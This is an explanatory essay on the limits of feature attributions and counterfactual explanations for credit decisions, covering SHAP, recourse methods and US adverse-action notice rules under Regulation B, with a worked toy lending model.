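A worst-case theorem does not establish how attributions perform on the models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training neural networks on tabular data and images. By running the networks on altered inputs, they could compare the networks' actual behaviour with what a reader would infer from the attributions.

The experiments covered two tasks. In the recourse task, the reader wants to know whether changing a feature would improve the output. In the spurious-feature task, the reader wants to know whether the output depends on a feature that should be irrelevant, such as the snow in the photographs of wolves. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. Simpler methods that examine only the model's behaviour near the input being explained did better on tabular data, but not on images.

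These results suggest that the theorem is relevant to models people would use, not only to strange functions. However, they don't cover the tree-based models common in lending or show how a method would perform on a particular lender's model.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) changed a model's internal features, rather than its inputs, and compared the effects with attributions from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and simpler methods. Most of the apparent associations between the attributions and the effects disappeared after statistical correction. Attributions for individual inputs contained some information about the direction of an effect, but averaging the attributions removed it. The methods could detect an inserted sentiment signal well above chance, but could not locate deletions. Greater agreement between methods did not go with greater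 agreement with the measured effects, so the fact that several methods give the same explanation is a weaker reason to trust it.

Correlated features cause a separate problem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) point out in *The Attribution Impossibility* that retraining a credit model with a different random seed can reverse the ranking of income and debt-to-income ratio.

### What the theorem leaves open

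The theorem doesn't apply to linear models. A reader who knows that the score is a weighted sum can calculate a feature's weight by dividing its attribution by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value. The reader can then use the weight to predict how any change in that feature would affect the score. But the attributions alone don't show that the model is linear.

The guarantee concerns the worst case, so a reader who knows which models are likely may predict better than chance. In the family of lenders above, correcting U and D leads to approval only if a is at least 2. Someone who knew that most lenders have smaller interactions would predict a refusal and usually be right, but that prediction would depend on this knowledge as well as on the attributions.

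Gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Bilodeau and colleagues show that gradients can be used to answer questions about very small changes, but it is hard to know how small a change has to be. In model B, the gradient at 60 percent is −0.1 per percentage point, which gives the right score for any cut down to 50 percent. Extending the same line to 0 percent would put the contribution at 8, when it is actually 0. The bend at 50 percent cannot be detected from the gradient at 60. Gradients are also of limited use for a yes-or-no feature, which cannot change by a small amount.

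Conditional Shapley values can escape too, because the credit they give to correlated features that the model ignores violates linearity.

### Running the model instead

Someone with access to the model can skip the attribution and run the model on the changed application. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that running the model repeatedly can answer a well-defined question better than complex attribution methods can. For example, a single run answers "Would the lender approve me if U and D were 0 and nothing else changed?" The question "Which of my faults mattered most?" is not well defined enough to answer this way.

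Questions about a whole range of changes need more runs, but the number can be manageable. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, about 18,400 random trials are enough to estimate what share of a precisely described set of changes would lead to approval, to within one percentage point with at least 95 percent confidence. That number doesn't depend on how many features the model has or how complicated it is.

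Random trials are much worse at finding rare exceptions. If only one change in 100,000 led to approval, 18,400 trials would find no such change about five times in six. To rule out every exception, an analyst has to test all the possibilities or know something about the model's structure.

Sampling can also test an attribution after a method has produced it. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) applies such a test to methods that select a set of important features. An analyst keeps only the selected features, restores a few of the others at random, and measures how often the output stays the same. In the toy model, D and I alone lead to refusal, and restoring H, U or both never changes that. H and D alone lead to approval, but restoring I, U or both leads to refusal. A few runs are enough to show that the second selection is a poor guide to the decision.

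Karimi (2026) argues in *Position* that accurate and complete answers to what-if questions require the true causal model of the relevant system. Karimi also treats "Why this decision?" and "Why would it differ if the input had been different?" as separate queries. For a question about the lender's outputs alone, the relevant model is the program that computes the score, which the lender already has. A causal model of the applicant's finances is needed when one change leads to another, as when someone clears arrears by running up a credit card.

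### How much the reader must already know

The examples so far suggest that attributions become useful when combined with knowledge of the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues develop this idea in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025). They start with the class of models that the reader considers possible. The output for one case rules out some of these models, and an explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if, for a large enough random sample of other inputs, there is some chance that it rules out a pattern of outputs on those inputs that was still possible before the explanation. Many explanations fail to meet even this weak requirement.

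| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even one with limited slopes | A function with limited slopes that change slowly |
| SHAP (interventional) | A decision tree of any depth, or a sum of one-feature trees of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |

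An anchor is a rule such as "applicants with D and I are refused", together with the share of matching cases for which it holds. An anchor without exceptions is informative for trees of any depth, because it gives the output for every case that matches the rule.

The argument about SHAP resembles the earlier proof. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one value with the applicant. A sufficiently deep tree can match any finite list of outputs for other people by giving each person a tiny region, without changing the applicant's SHAP values. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ final branches, which limits how many of these regions it can add.

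This is of little help to a lender that uses gradient-boosted trees. Each tree may be shallow, but a sum of 100 trees of depth 3 can require a depth of up to 300 when written as a single tree. SHAP would still count as informative under the theorem, but with up to 2³⁰⁰ branches, the same attributions could be compatible with many different ways the output would change.

Günther and colleagues also prove that if one explanation of a given type is uninformative for the class, so is any finite number of them (for anchors, provided they don't overlap). This is relevant to the common practice of averaging SHAP values over many cases to describe a whole model. The result concerns what a reader can rule out with certainty, and the researchers leave open whether many explanations could support probable conclusions.

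They still see a use for explanations, since a fallible hint can help someone explore data or debug code. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, a blog post about explanation methods in general, likewise objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that people shouldn't rely on these methods until researchers have perfectly defined what the methods measure. This argument is persuasive for a developer who uses SHAP to find a suspicious feature and then reruns the model to check it, but less so for a refused applicant, who usually has no way to check.

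### Limits on curvature

Limiting how steep a model can be does not ensure that attributions show how its output would change. The outputs of models A and B never change by more than 0.1 per percentage point of utilisation, yet the two models have the same attribution and respond in opposite ways. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) reports problems with SHAP for models that meet such a limit, and for models that are differentiable any number of times, which can still bend very sharply.

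A limit on how fast the slope changes is more useful. Suppose the lender guarantees that the slope of its utilisation curve changes by at most 0.001 per percentage point. An attribution of 2 means the curve rises by 2 between 0 and 60 percent, or by about 0.033 per point on average. The average slope between 50 and 60 percent can differ from this by at most 0.025, because the midpoints of the two ranges are 25 points apart. Cutting utilisation from 60 to 50 percent therefore lowers the score by between 0.08 and 0.58. If the limit were 0.002, we could no longer tell from the attribution whether the score would rise or fall.

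Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove a general result of this kind. It covers methods that are complete for a fixed reference, satisfy the broader version of linearity, give nothing to unused features, and don't react too strongly to small changes in the model. The attributions from such a method equal

slope × (input − reference) + error.

If all features lie between 0 and 1, the size of the error is at most LdM/2. Here d is the number of features, M is the greatest curvature of the model, including curvature from interactions, and L measures how sensitive the attributions are to changes in the model. For a linear model, M is 0, so the error is 0. In the toy model, d and M are both 4, and L is at least 1 for any complete method, so the bound is at least 8, which is too large to be useful for a score of 9.5. The actual error for Shapley values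 is about 2.8, all of it from the interaction between H and U.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider completeness too restrictive and propose keeping only linearity. In one version of their approach, a feature's attribution is the average output when that feature has its actual value and the others vary evenly over their ranges. This attribution still doesn't show how the applicant's score would change. In the toy model, the average score is 4.75 with a short history and 2.75 without one, a difference of 2, but for an applicant with high utilisation, correcting the short history lowers the score by 4.

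### Choosing the comparison or the training

An analyst can also make an attribution more relevant by choosing a reference that closely matches the change the reader has in mind. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) gives a guarantee for Integrated Gradients, motivated by medical uses. It defines the ideal reference as the true counterfactual, the input that the case should be compared with. If the model's slopes are limited and change slowly, a reference closer to this ideal has a smaller upper bound on its error, though the error itself may not be smaller.

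Suppose the reference is the application with U and D corrected but not H and I. For the first lender's model, the attributions are then 4 for U and 3 for D, which add up to 7, exactly the fall in the score. For the second lender's model, they are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, so the attributions now distinguish the two lenders. The impossibility theorem no longer applies, because the reference is the case the question is about. But to calculate these attributions, the analyst has to run the model on that application, which already answers the question.

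Developers can instead train the model so that the missing assumption holds. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only with respect to a stated set of interventions and a tolerance. The attribution must predict the effects of those interventions within the tolerance, and the model's training must have covered the altered inputs. By this standard, gradients fail because they describe the effects of very small changes, and people make larger ones. Methods that replace inputs fail because the model may not have been trained on the resulting inputs. A lender whose attributions rely on removing entries could meet the training requirement by including files with missing entries in the training data. It would still have to check that the attributions predict the effects of the corrections that applicants ask about.

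### What a zero can establish

Changing a feature can change the output even if the feature's attribution is zero, though people often take zero to mean that the feature doesn't matter. Suppose the toy model's first term were 4HU − 2H instead of 4HU. H would then have a Shapley value of 0 for our applicant, because switching it lowers the score by 2 in half of the orders and raises it by 2 in the other half. But correcting H would lower the score by 2.

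Looking at more cases can expose this, since someone with a short history and low utilisation would get −2 for H. Practitioners often average a feature's absolute SHAP values over all their data, then discard features with low averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that even this can fail. It constructs a function, on data arranged in a ring, that clearly depends on a feature whose SHAP value is 0 at every data point. Interventional SHAP combines feature values from different data points, and many of these combinations fall outside the ring. The function's values outside the ring are chosen to cancel the feature's contribution everywhere on it.

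They propose shuffling each column of the data independently and calculating the SHAP values for the shuffled rows, which then include the combinations missing from the original data. If a feature's SHAP value is 0 for all possible combinations, the function doesn't depend on that feature. If the average is small, discarding the feature changes the outputs for the shuffled data only slightly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for KernelSHAP that holds even when it approximates the true Shapley values badly. An auditor could use this to check whether a lender's model relies much on a feature overall, but an applicant still wouldn't know how changing that feature would affect their own score.

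## Counterfactual explanations and what they leave out

An applicant who can't run the lender's model can ask the lender to report a small change that would have led to approval. Researchers call such a report a counterfactual explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes a hypothetical lender that refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and tells them it would have offered the loan if they had earned £45,000. The paper proposes that such explanations should help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better one. They don't require the lender to disclose how its model works or the applicant to follow the calculation.

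### Searching for the nearest approval

Wachter and colleagues look for the input closest to the applicant's own that gets the desired output. If f is the model, x the actual input and y′ the desired output, they search for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ[f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′).

The squared term measures how far the new output is from the desired one, and d measures how far the new input is from the actual one. The weight λ sets how much the first counts relative to the second. In practice, the search solves for x′ repeatedly and raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

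In the toy model, let f be 1 for refusal and 0 for approval, let y′ be 0, and let d be the number of corrected faults. Changing nothing gives an objective value of λ, correcting one fault gives λ + 1, and the lowest value for an approval is 2. The search therefore changes nothing when λ is below 2 and finds approvals that need two corrections when λ is above 2.

The analyst has to choose carefully which output f represents. Suppose f is the score instead and y′ is the threshold of 3.5. Correcting U and I gives a score of 3, while correcting D and I gives 4. Both scores are 0.5 away from the target and both need two corrections, so the two options are equally good under the formula, although the lender would approve the application with the first pair of corrections and refuse it with the second.

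The distance measure matters even more. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of feature k from its own median in the data. Dividing by it makes a change count for less in a feature that varies widely. Adding up absolute changes rather than squared ones tends to leave most features alone, which keeps the explanation short. The MAD of a yes-or-no feature is 0 unless its two values are equally common, so for the toy model we simply count corrections.

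Wachter and colleagues tested several distance measures on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and admission test score. They used each one to find what a student would have needed for an average prediction. For one student with a grade-point average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3, the ordinary squared distance gave a grade-point average of 8.4, far above the usual four-point scale. For the same student, the MAD-weighted distance left the grade-point average unchanged and raised the test score to 34.9.

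The answers for the two Black students in the example also changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The MAD-weighted answers for the three white students left race unchanged. Wachter and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that race is irrelevant, because a counterfactual explanation describes only some of the inputs a decision depends on.

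### Four equally small corrections

Our applicant has four nearest approvals, reached by correcting H and D, H and I, U and D, or U and I. These pairs are also the causes of the refusal under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. The lender might report only one pair: "We would have approved you without the high utilisation and the delinquency."

If the applicant knows that no smaller correction works, they can infer that correcting any single fault would fail. They then know the lender's decision on 6 of the 16 possible applications, including the original and the one the lender described, but not on the other 10. The table shows three lenders that could all truthfully give this explanation.

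| Lender's rule | Decision if H and D are corrected | Decision if H and U are corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The toy model | Approval | Refusal |
| Refuse anyone with three or more faults | Approval | Approval |
| Refuse anyone with high utilisation or a delinquency | Refusal | Refusal |

The applicant therefore doesn't know that correcting H would work as well as correcting U. This could cost them money, since they may pay down debt when they could have waited for their credit history to grow longer. They also don't know that correcting only H and U would fail. Someone who had already paid down their cards might reasonably hope that a longer history would make up for the delinquency, but they would be refused again.

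Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, because the nearest one may involve something they can't change. Searching from different random starting points can produce such a set. As noted earlier, an applicant who had the full list of four pairs could work out 11 of the 16 decisions.

### Missing reasons and missing rules

Even a complete list of pairs doesn't rank the faults. Baron quotes a review by Verma and colleagues, who object that counterfactual explanations do not identify the "principal reason" for a decision. In the toy model, no pair can do so. The correction that the lender described works only if both U and D are corrected, but the applicant could get approval by correcting H and I instead.

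Belahcen and Mussard suggest finding a counterfactual first, then dividing the improvement among its changes. In one of their examples, an applicant has no checking account and a poor credit history, and the counterfactual changes both. Part of the improvement appears only when both change. Their method gives the checking account more of this joint part than an equal split would, and the difference is 7.4 percent of the total improvement. These shares describe how much each change contributed to this counterfactual, not whether other counterfactuals exist.

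White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, make the broader criticism that a counterfactual explanation omits the relative importance of the causes and any interactions between them. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to Mr Jones, a 45-year-old graduate with an income of $32,000, and explains that it would have approved him at $35,000. That explanation is the same whether the model is completely insensitive to income below $35,000 or would have approved him at $34,000 if he had also enrolled on an MBA.

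White and d'Avila Garcez conclude, following Woodward, that a satisfactory explanation needs both an approximately true equation relating the inputs to the output and individual counterfactuals that the equation supports. They compare giving counterfactuals alone to a physics that lists cases without looking for the governing equations. Their method, CLEAR, fits a weighted regression around the case, as LIME does, but includes counterfactuals found by running the model. It then reports the equation's error on these counterfactuals. For one person in a standard income dataset, a neural network gave a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing the person's marital status to married raised the probability to 0.57, while CLEAR's equation predicted 0.61, an error of 0.04.

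An equation helps only if it has the right form. If CLEAR included the product of H and U in its equation, it could recover the toy model's score exactly, and the applicant could work out all 16 decisions. No equation that only adds up the four faults can match them all, and the applicant could not tell from a small error on the reported counterfactuals which other decisions it gets wrong. White and d'Avila Garcez also accept that an accurate equation may be too complicated for most bank customers, and suggest giving different users different levels of detail. Wachter and colleagues give a similar reason for leaving out the model's logic. A single counterfactual is enough for an applicant who intends to make exactly that change, but an applicant choosing between several changes needs either the equation or an answer about each one.

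### Causes that the nearest change can miss

Baron asks whether counterfactual explanations at least identify the causes of an output correctly. He distinguishes "basic causal certification", which guarantees that all the causal information in an explanation is genuine, from "complete causal certification", which also guarantees that the explanation includes every cause. Following Woodward and Pearl, he counts an input as a cause if some possible change to it, with the other inputs held fixed, would change the output.

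His main example is Sara, who is 25, earns 60,000, has savings of 20,000 and owes 200,000. The bank refuses her a loan and reports three small changes, each of which would have reversed the decision: earning 4,000 more, having 4,000 more in savings, or being six years younger. Income, savings and age all pass the test, so all three are causes. Her debt may also be a cause, if the bank would have approved her without it. The test sets no limit on the size of a change, but a search for the smallest changes can leave out the debt because clearing 200,000 is a much larger change than the other three.

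In a second example, Alex suspects that a bank refused him because of his race. Baron supposes that the bank measures distance so that changing race always counts as a larger change than changing anything else. Its explanations then mention income, savings or debt but never race, even if changing race alone would have reversed the decision. Race can also be left out without any bad intent, because many methods consider only changes that people can make. This restriction makes explanations more useful as advice but can make them less useful for contesting a decision.

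Most counterfactuals change several inputs at once. Baron treats such a group of inputs as one variable. If changing the group reverses the output, the group is a cause and its members are parts of a cause. Every correct counterfactual changes some such group, so he concludes that the standard approach always passes the basic test. It still fails the complete test, and allowing groups makes this failure worse because it adds many more causes to miss. For example, Alex's race might matter only in combination with his income.

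Baron's basic guarantee needs a minimality condition, because the argument for it allows unnecessary inputs to count as parts of a cause. Suppose again that the lender's form has a question about moving house, which the model ignores. Changing that answer along with U and D reverses the refusal, so this group passes the test and moving house becomes part of a cause. The minimality condition in the Halpern–Pearl definitions rules this out. An exact search for the nearest change would leave out an ignored input, since changing it only adds distance, but an approximate search might include it. Even an exact search can combine two small changes where a larger change to one input would be enough. If Mr Jones could get the loan with $34,000 and an MBA or with $35,000 alone, income is a cause by itself and the MBA is not needed.

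Baron proposes giving people a complete list of causes and a separate list of practical changes. To find the causes, an analyst tests changes of any size to every input and every group of inputs. His sample list has exactly three causes. The first is a single input, the second combines two others, and the third combines three more. He suggests putting the list in a searchable database, where someone like Alex could check whether race was a cause. With the minimality condition, the list for our applicant would contain the four pairs.

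Baron leaves open whether anyone can compute such lists for real models, since the number of groups doubles with every added input. The list also shows which inputs are causes but not which values would reverse the decision. Sara would learn that her income was a cause, but not whether she needed to earn 4,000 more or 400,000 more. The list of practical changes would give such values, but only for the few changes it includes.

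### Large weights that change nothing

In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) define an explanation as a minimal set of features whose replacement changes the decision. Each feature is replaced with an alternative value chosen beforehand, such as its average, and the set is minimal if replacing only some of its features would not change the decision. They argue that such sets explain decisions better than importance weights, their name for feature attributions such as Shapley values.

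One reason is that a decision can ignore most of what happens to a score. In credit terms, their first example is a lender that refuses anyone whose score is at least 1, where

s = A + B + 10AC + 10BC

and A, B and C are faults. An applicant with all three scores 22, and the Shapley values are 6 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C. Yet C never affects the decision. If A or B is present, the score is at least 1 without C, and if neither is present, the score is 0 with or without it. An applicant who worked on the fault with the largest weight would gain nothing.

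Dividing the decision instead of the score solves this problem, giving A and B 1/2 each and C 0. But these weights still don't show whether the applicant must correct both faults or only one. The original lender requires both to be corrected. A lender that refuses only people who have both A and B would produce the same weights, even though correcting either fault would then be enough.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues found this second problem in real loan data. From 71,938 three-year Lending Club loans, all at 13 percent interest, they used 70 percent to train a logistic regression that predicts default from 12 features. A simulated lender refused anyone whose predicted probability of default was above 23 percent. They then used SHAP to divide the decision, rather than the score, among the features here too. For two of the refused applicants, SHAP identified the same features as most important.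 But one applicant had 6 counterfactual explanations and the other had 15, and they shared only the explanation that the requested loan was too large.

For the applicant with 15 explanations, the researchers then considered only changes to the loan amount and income. SHAP gave each a weight of 0.5, and replacing either with its average would have led to approval. When they lowered the lender's threshold by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes, but both weights were still 0.5. A logistic regression has no interactions on the log-odds scale, so the threshold alone made the effect of one change depend on the other.

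These explanations depend on the choice of alternative values, just as attributions depend on a reference. The applicant with 6 explanations had asked for $16,122 more than the average loan. The researchers also predicted alternative values from the applicant's other features, using data on people whom the lender would approve. Compared with those values, the requested amount was only $123 too high, but the applicant's income was $32,568 too low, and low income was the only remaining explanation. Fernández-Loría and colleagues think averages may suit an investor deciding whether to fund a loan, while comparisons with similar approved applicants may suit the applicant. Either choice can miss a cause that appears only at some other value.

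### From changed entries to actions

A counterfactual can be true without offering recourse, which is something a person can do to get a better decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give the example of a man who learns that a system would not have warned him about his heart if he were female. Their method lets the analyst assign a penalty to each change, with an infinite penalty for changes that nobody can make, so that the search for counterfactuals favors practical changes.

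Costs alone don't capture the fact that changing one thing can change another. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, illustrate this with someone who has a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The lender approves applicants if

salary + 5 × balance ≥ $225,000.

This person's total is $200,000. If only one entry changes, the salary must rise to $100,000 or the balance to $30,000. But if people save 30 percent of their salary, each extra dollar of salary also adds 30 cents to the balance. The total then rises by 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 dollars, so a $10,000 raise is enough.

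Karimi and colleagues calculate this in three steps, using a causal model of the applicant's finances:

1. Infer what the model's equations leave unexplained. Thirty percent of the salary is $22,500, so $2,500 of the balance must come from elsewhere.
2. Make the change, here by setting the salary to $85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. The balance becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000, and the total is $225,000.

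They then look for the least demanding action whose combined effects reverse the decision. By their measure, the raise takes about half as much effort as adding $5,000 directly to the balance. The recommendation depends on the accuracy of the equation behind it. If this person saved none of the raise, the total would be $210,000 and the lender would refuse again.

Side effects can also work against the applicant, as in the earlier case of someone who clears arrears by running up a credit card. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing just the inputs named in a counterfactual generally produces the application it describes only if none of those inputs affects any other. Otherwise, the person must also keep the other inputs from changing, which may be difficult or impossible. The causal approach also distinguishes whether a person can set an input directly from whether it can change at all.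 Applicants can't set their own credit scores, for example, but a score may improve after they save more. A method that treated the score as fixed would overlook that option.

The researchers tested their method on the German Credit data. The model classified a 32-year-old man as risky when he applied to borrow $1,938 over 24 months. The nearest counterfactual was the same man six years older. The causal method recommended applying a year later for $800 less, which would in turn shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By the researchers' measure, this took 42 percent less effort. Across 50 people classified as risky, following the nearest counterfactual required on average 39 percent more effort than following the causal method when the model was a logistic regression, and 65 percent more when it was a decision tree.

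These figures show what the method could save if its causal equations are right. The researchers estimated those equations by fitting linear regressions to the data, and nobody tested whether applicants' circumstances would really change as the equations predicted. White and d'Avila Garcez consider this the main limit on causal recourse, because the true causal model is rarely known.

The earlier example of the person who opened dummy credit card accounts shows a second gap, between the model and the outcome it predicts. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) warn in *From What Ifs to Insights* that counterfactual explanations can recommend changes that don't improve the real outcome. If a lender noticed applicants making such a change, it could stop using that feature, and the same advice would then fail for the next applicant.

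### Current methods and changing models

Recent methods try to avoid recommending applications unlike any that real people submit. Wachter and colleagues had already noticed this problem in image recognition, where the same kind of search produces adversarial perturbations, changes that make a classifier give a different label but are too small for people to notice. The altered images seem to lie just outside the range of real ones.

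For tabular data such as credit files, *P2CE* (de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2026) adds an outlier detector that rejects unusual combinations of features. It also returns several options instead of one, and compares them on the average size of the changes, the largest single change and the number of features changed. It keeps an option only if no other realistic option is at least as good on all three measures and better on one. To save time, it uses SHAP values to estimate how far further changes could move the prediction, and skips changes that seem unable to move it to the threshold. In tests on three datasets, it found better solutions in less time than related methods.

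The filter can remove options that would lead to approval. Suppose that almost everyone with a delinquency also has recent inquiries. An application with the delinquency but no inquiries would then look unrealistic, so the method would drop two of our applicant's four options (H and I, and U and I), even though the lender would approve both. An applicant who saw only the remaining options might conclude that the inquiries played no part in the refusal.

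Other current work concerns whether advice suits a particular person and how well it holds up over time. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) addresses personalization, since a change that is easy for one applicant may be impossible for another. *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for comparing recourse methods reproducibly, cites research on counterfactuals that remain valid after a model changes and on the added burden of making them robust.

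Robustness matters because the lender may change its model or threshold before applicants have time to act and reapply. When features can take any value, the nearest approval usually lies right at the threshold, as it does for the person whose total reaches exactly $225,000, so even a slightly stricter lender would refuse. Our applicant's four options are equally near, but some are safer than others. Correcting D with either H or U brings the score down to 2.5, while correcting I with either of them brings it down to 3. If the lender lowered its threshold from 3.5 to 2.75, only the corrections that include D would still work. If it switched to the additive model discussed earlier, none of the four would work.

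Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could either keep using the old model for people who received an explanation from it, or promise by contract to approve anyone who makes the stated change within a set period. The promise would protect an applicant who corrected U and D, but one who corrected H and D instead would still depend on whatever model the lender was using by then.

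## Reasons for refusing credit in US and EU law

US law entitles an applicant who is refused credit to the lender's reasons, but not to a counterfactual explanation. The duty to give reasons comes from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a statute against discrimination in lending, and a federal rule called Regulation B sets out the details. The duty also covers unfavourable changes to existing credit and refusals to increase it. These are all "adverse actions", and the lender states its reasons in an adverse action notice. The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that they have a right to ask for them.

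### What a US lender must disclose

The *Comment for 1002.9* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, interprets this duty. A lender must disclose its principal reasons, and these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If it used a scoring system, it can name only factors that the system scored, and it can't omit any that was a principal reason. It must name a factor such as the age of a car even if the applicant may not see how it relates to repaying a loan. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

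The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". With a simple scorecard, applicants can usually guess whether their value was too high or too low, but with a model that contains interactions they may guess wrong. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records in which the age of the credit file could count for or against an applicant, depending on utilisation.

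A truthful notice can therefore leave the what-if question almost unanswered. Suppose the lender with the toy model, s = 4HU + 3D + 2.5I, gives our applicant two reasons, delinquency (D) and recent inquiries (I). A lender that scored only those two features, with s = 3D + 2.5I, would give the same reasons but approve the applicant after either was corrected, whereas the toy model refuses the applicant even after both are corrected. From the notice alone, the applicant knows the decision on only 1 of the 16 possible applications, the one they submitted.

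The reasons a lender must give depend on its actual procedure as well as its decisions. If a negative factor triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that factor. If an application goes through both a scoring system and a person's review, the lender must give reasons from the stage the application failed. A lender using the earlier program, which stops once it finds a short history (H) and high utilisation (U), would apparently have to name those two faults, even though the program makes the same decisions as the toy model. In this respect the law matches the Halpern–Pearl definitions, under which the causes can depend on steps that an outsider cannot see.

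Regulation B also separates the causes of a score from the causes of a refusal. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that used a credit score must disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. According to the CFPB, this list does not satisfy the duty under Regulation B to give reasons for the refusal.

The official comments on Regulation B describe two acceptable methods for choosing reasons from a scoring system, though the regulation doesn't prescribe one. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who barely passed, or with the average for all applicants. It then names the factors with the largest shortfalls. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar.

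Even these two can give different reasons. The additive lender from earlier uses the score s = 2H + 2U + 3D + 2.5I and the same threshold of 3.5. Suppose "just passed" means a score between 3 and 3.5. Only applicants with a delinquency and no other fault score in that range. Suppose also that 30 percent of all applicants have a delinquency, 10 percent have recent inquiries, and each of the other two faults affects half of them. The table shows how much each fault adds to our applicant's score beyond the average for the comparison group.

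| Fault | Compared with applicants who just passed | Compared with all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| H, short history | 2 | 1 |
| U, high utilisation | 2 | 1 |
| D, delinquency | 0 | 2.1 |
| I, recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.25 |

Inquiries rank first in both columns. Delinquency ranks second in the comparison with all applicants, but last in the comparison with those who just passed, because they all have a delinquency too. Neither method applies directly to the toy model, which does not assign separate points to H and U.

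### Deterring discrimination and informing applicants

Shanklin and colleagues identify two purposes of these notices in the legislative history. One is to deter discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. The other is to tell applicants where their applications fell short, so that they can improve them or correct errors in their records.

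Deterring discrimination requires lenders to disclose the actual causes of a refusal. A lender that refused someone because of race must not be able to give a harmless reason instead, even though the applicant can do nothing about the true one. Educating applicants means telling them which possible errors are worth checking and which changes are worth making. Baron's proposal to list causes and practical changes separately would serve both purposes. Regulation B's accuracy rule is mainly about causes, and no rule in the comments requires that correcting the named factors lead to approval.

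### Withdrawn guidance and a new rule

The CFPB issued circulars about adverse action notices in 2022 and 2023. In the first, it explained that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. In the second, it warned lenders not to pick a reason from the list on Regulation B's sample forms if it wasn't the real one.

The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. Its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), describes a new policy of issuing guidance only where it is necessary and reduces compliance burdens. The CFPB added that the withdrawals were not necessarily final.

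Lenders that use complex models still have a duty to give reasons, because that duty comes from the statute and the regulation. The withdrawn circulars were non-binding interpretations, and the official comments on accuracy are still in place. However, the CFPB announced that it would reduce its own enforcement to what statutes require and would not prioritise action against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance. It noted that states and other federal agencies have overlapping powers.

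The CFPB then amended Regulation B in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The amendments leave the section on notices unchanged. They mainly remove the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could count as discrimination if it disproportionately harmed a protected group without a legitimate justification. The test had been in the regulation since 1977. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) objects that removing it contradicts 50 years of authority from Congress, the courts and regulators.

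Treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic is still illegal, and Shanklin and colleagues consider this the main kind of discrimination that notices deter. The CFPB also still prohibits neutral criteria that a lender designs or applies as proxies to favour or disadvantage a protected group. Notices are less useful against proxies, because a lender that deliberately used length of residence as a stand-in for national origin could accurately give length of residence as its reason without revealing the intention behind it.

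### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair and colleagues propose a way to choose reasons when the model is too complicated for a table of points. The lender

1. groups closely related features into factors, such as several measures of late payment;
2. chooses a reference application that it would approve;
3. uses Shapley values to divide the difference in log-odds between the applicant and the reference among the factors;
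4. names the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues chose it as a case study because it came from industry. Wells Fargo later filed a patent application for it.

Nair and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers, with ten features per record. Their neural network predicted each applicant's probability of default, and any probability above 25 percent led to refusal. The reference had a default probability of 1.6 percent. The table shows the results for two refused applicants.

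| Factor | Applicant with a 29.4% default probability | Applicant with an 85.8% default probability |
|---|---|---|
| Balances | 0.126 | −0.328 |
| Age of credit file | 1.925 | 1.785 |
| Utilisation | 0.018 | −0.018 |
| Past-due accounts | 0 | 4.476 |
| Inquiries | 1.173 | 0 |
| Total difference in log-odds | 3.24 | 5.91 |

The lender would tell the lower-risk applicant about the age of their credit file and their inquiries, and the higher-risk applicant about their past-due accounts and the age of their file. Without grouping, three of the higher-risk applicant's four largest shares would belong to different measures of late payment, and a notice listing four reasons would repeat much the same reason three times.

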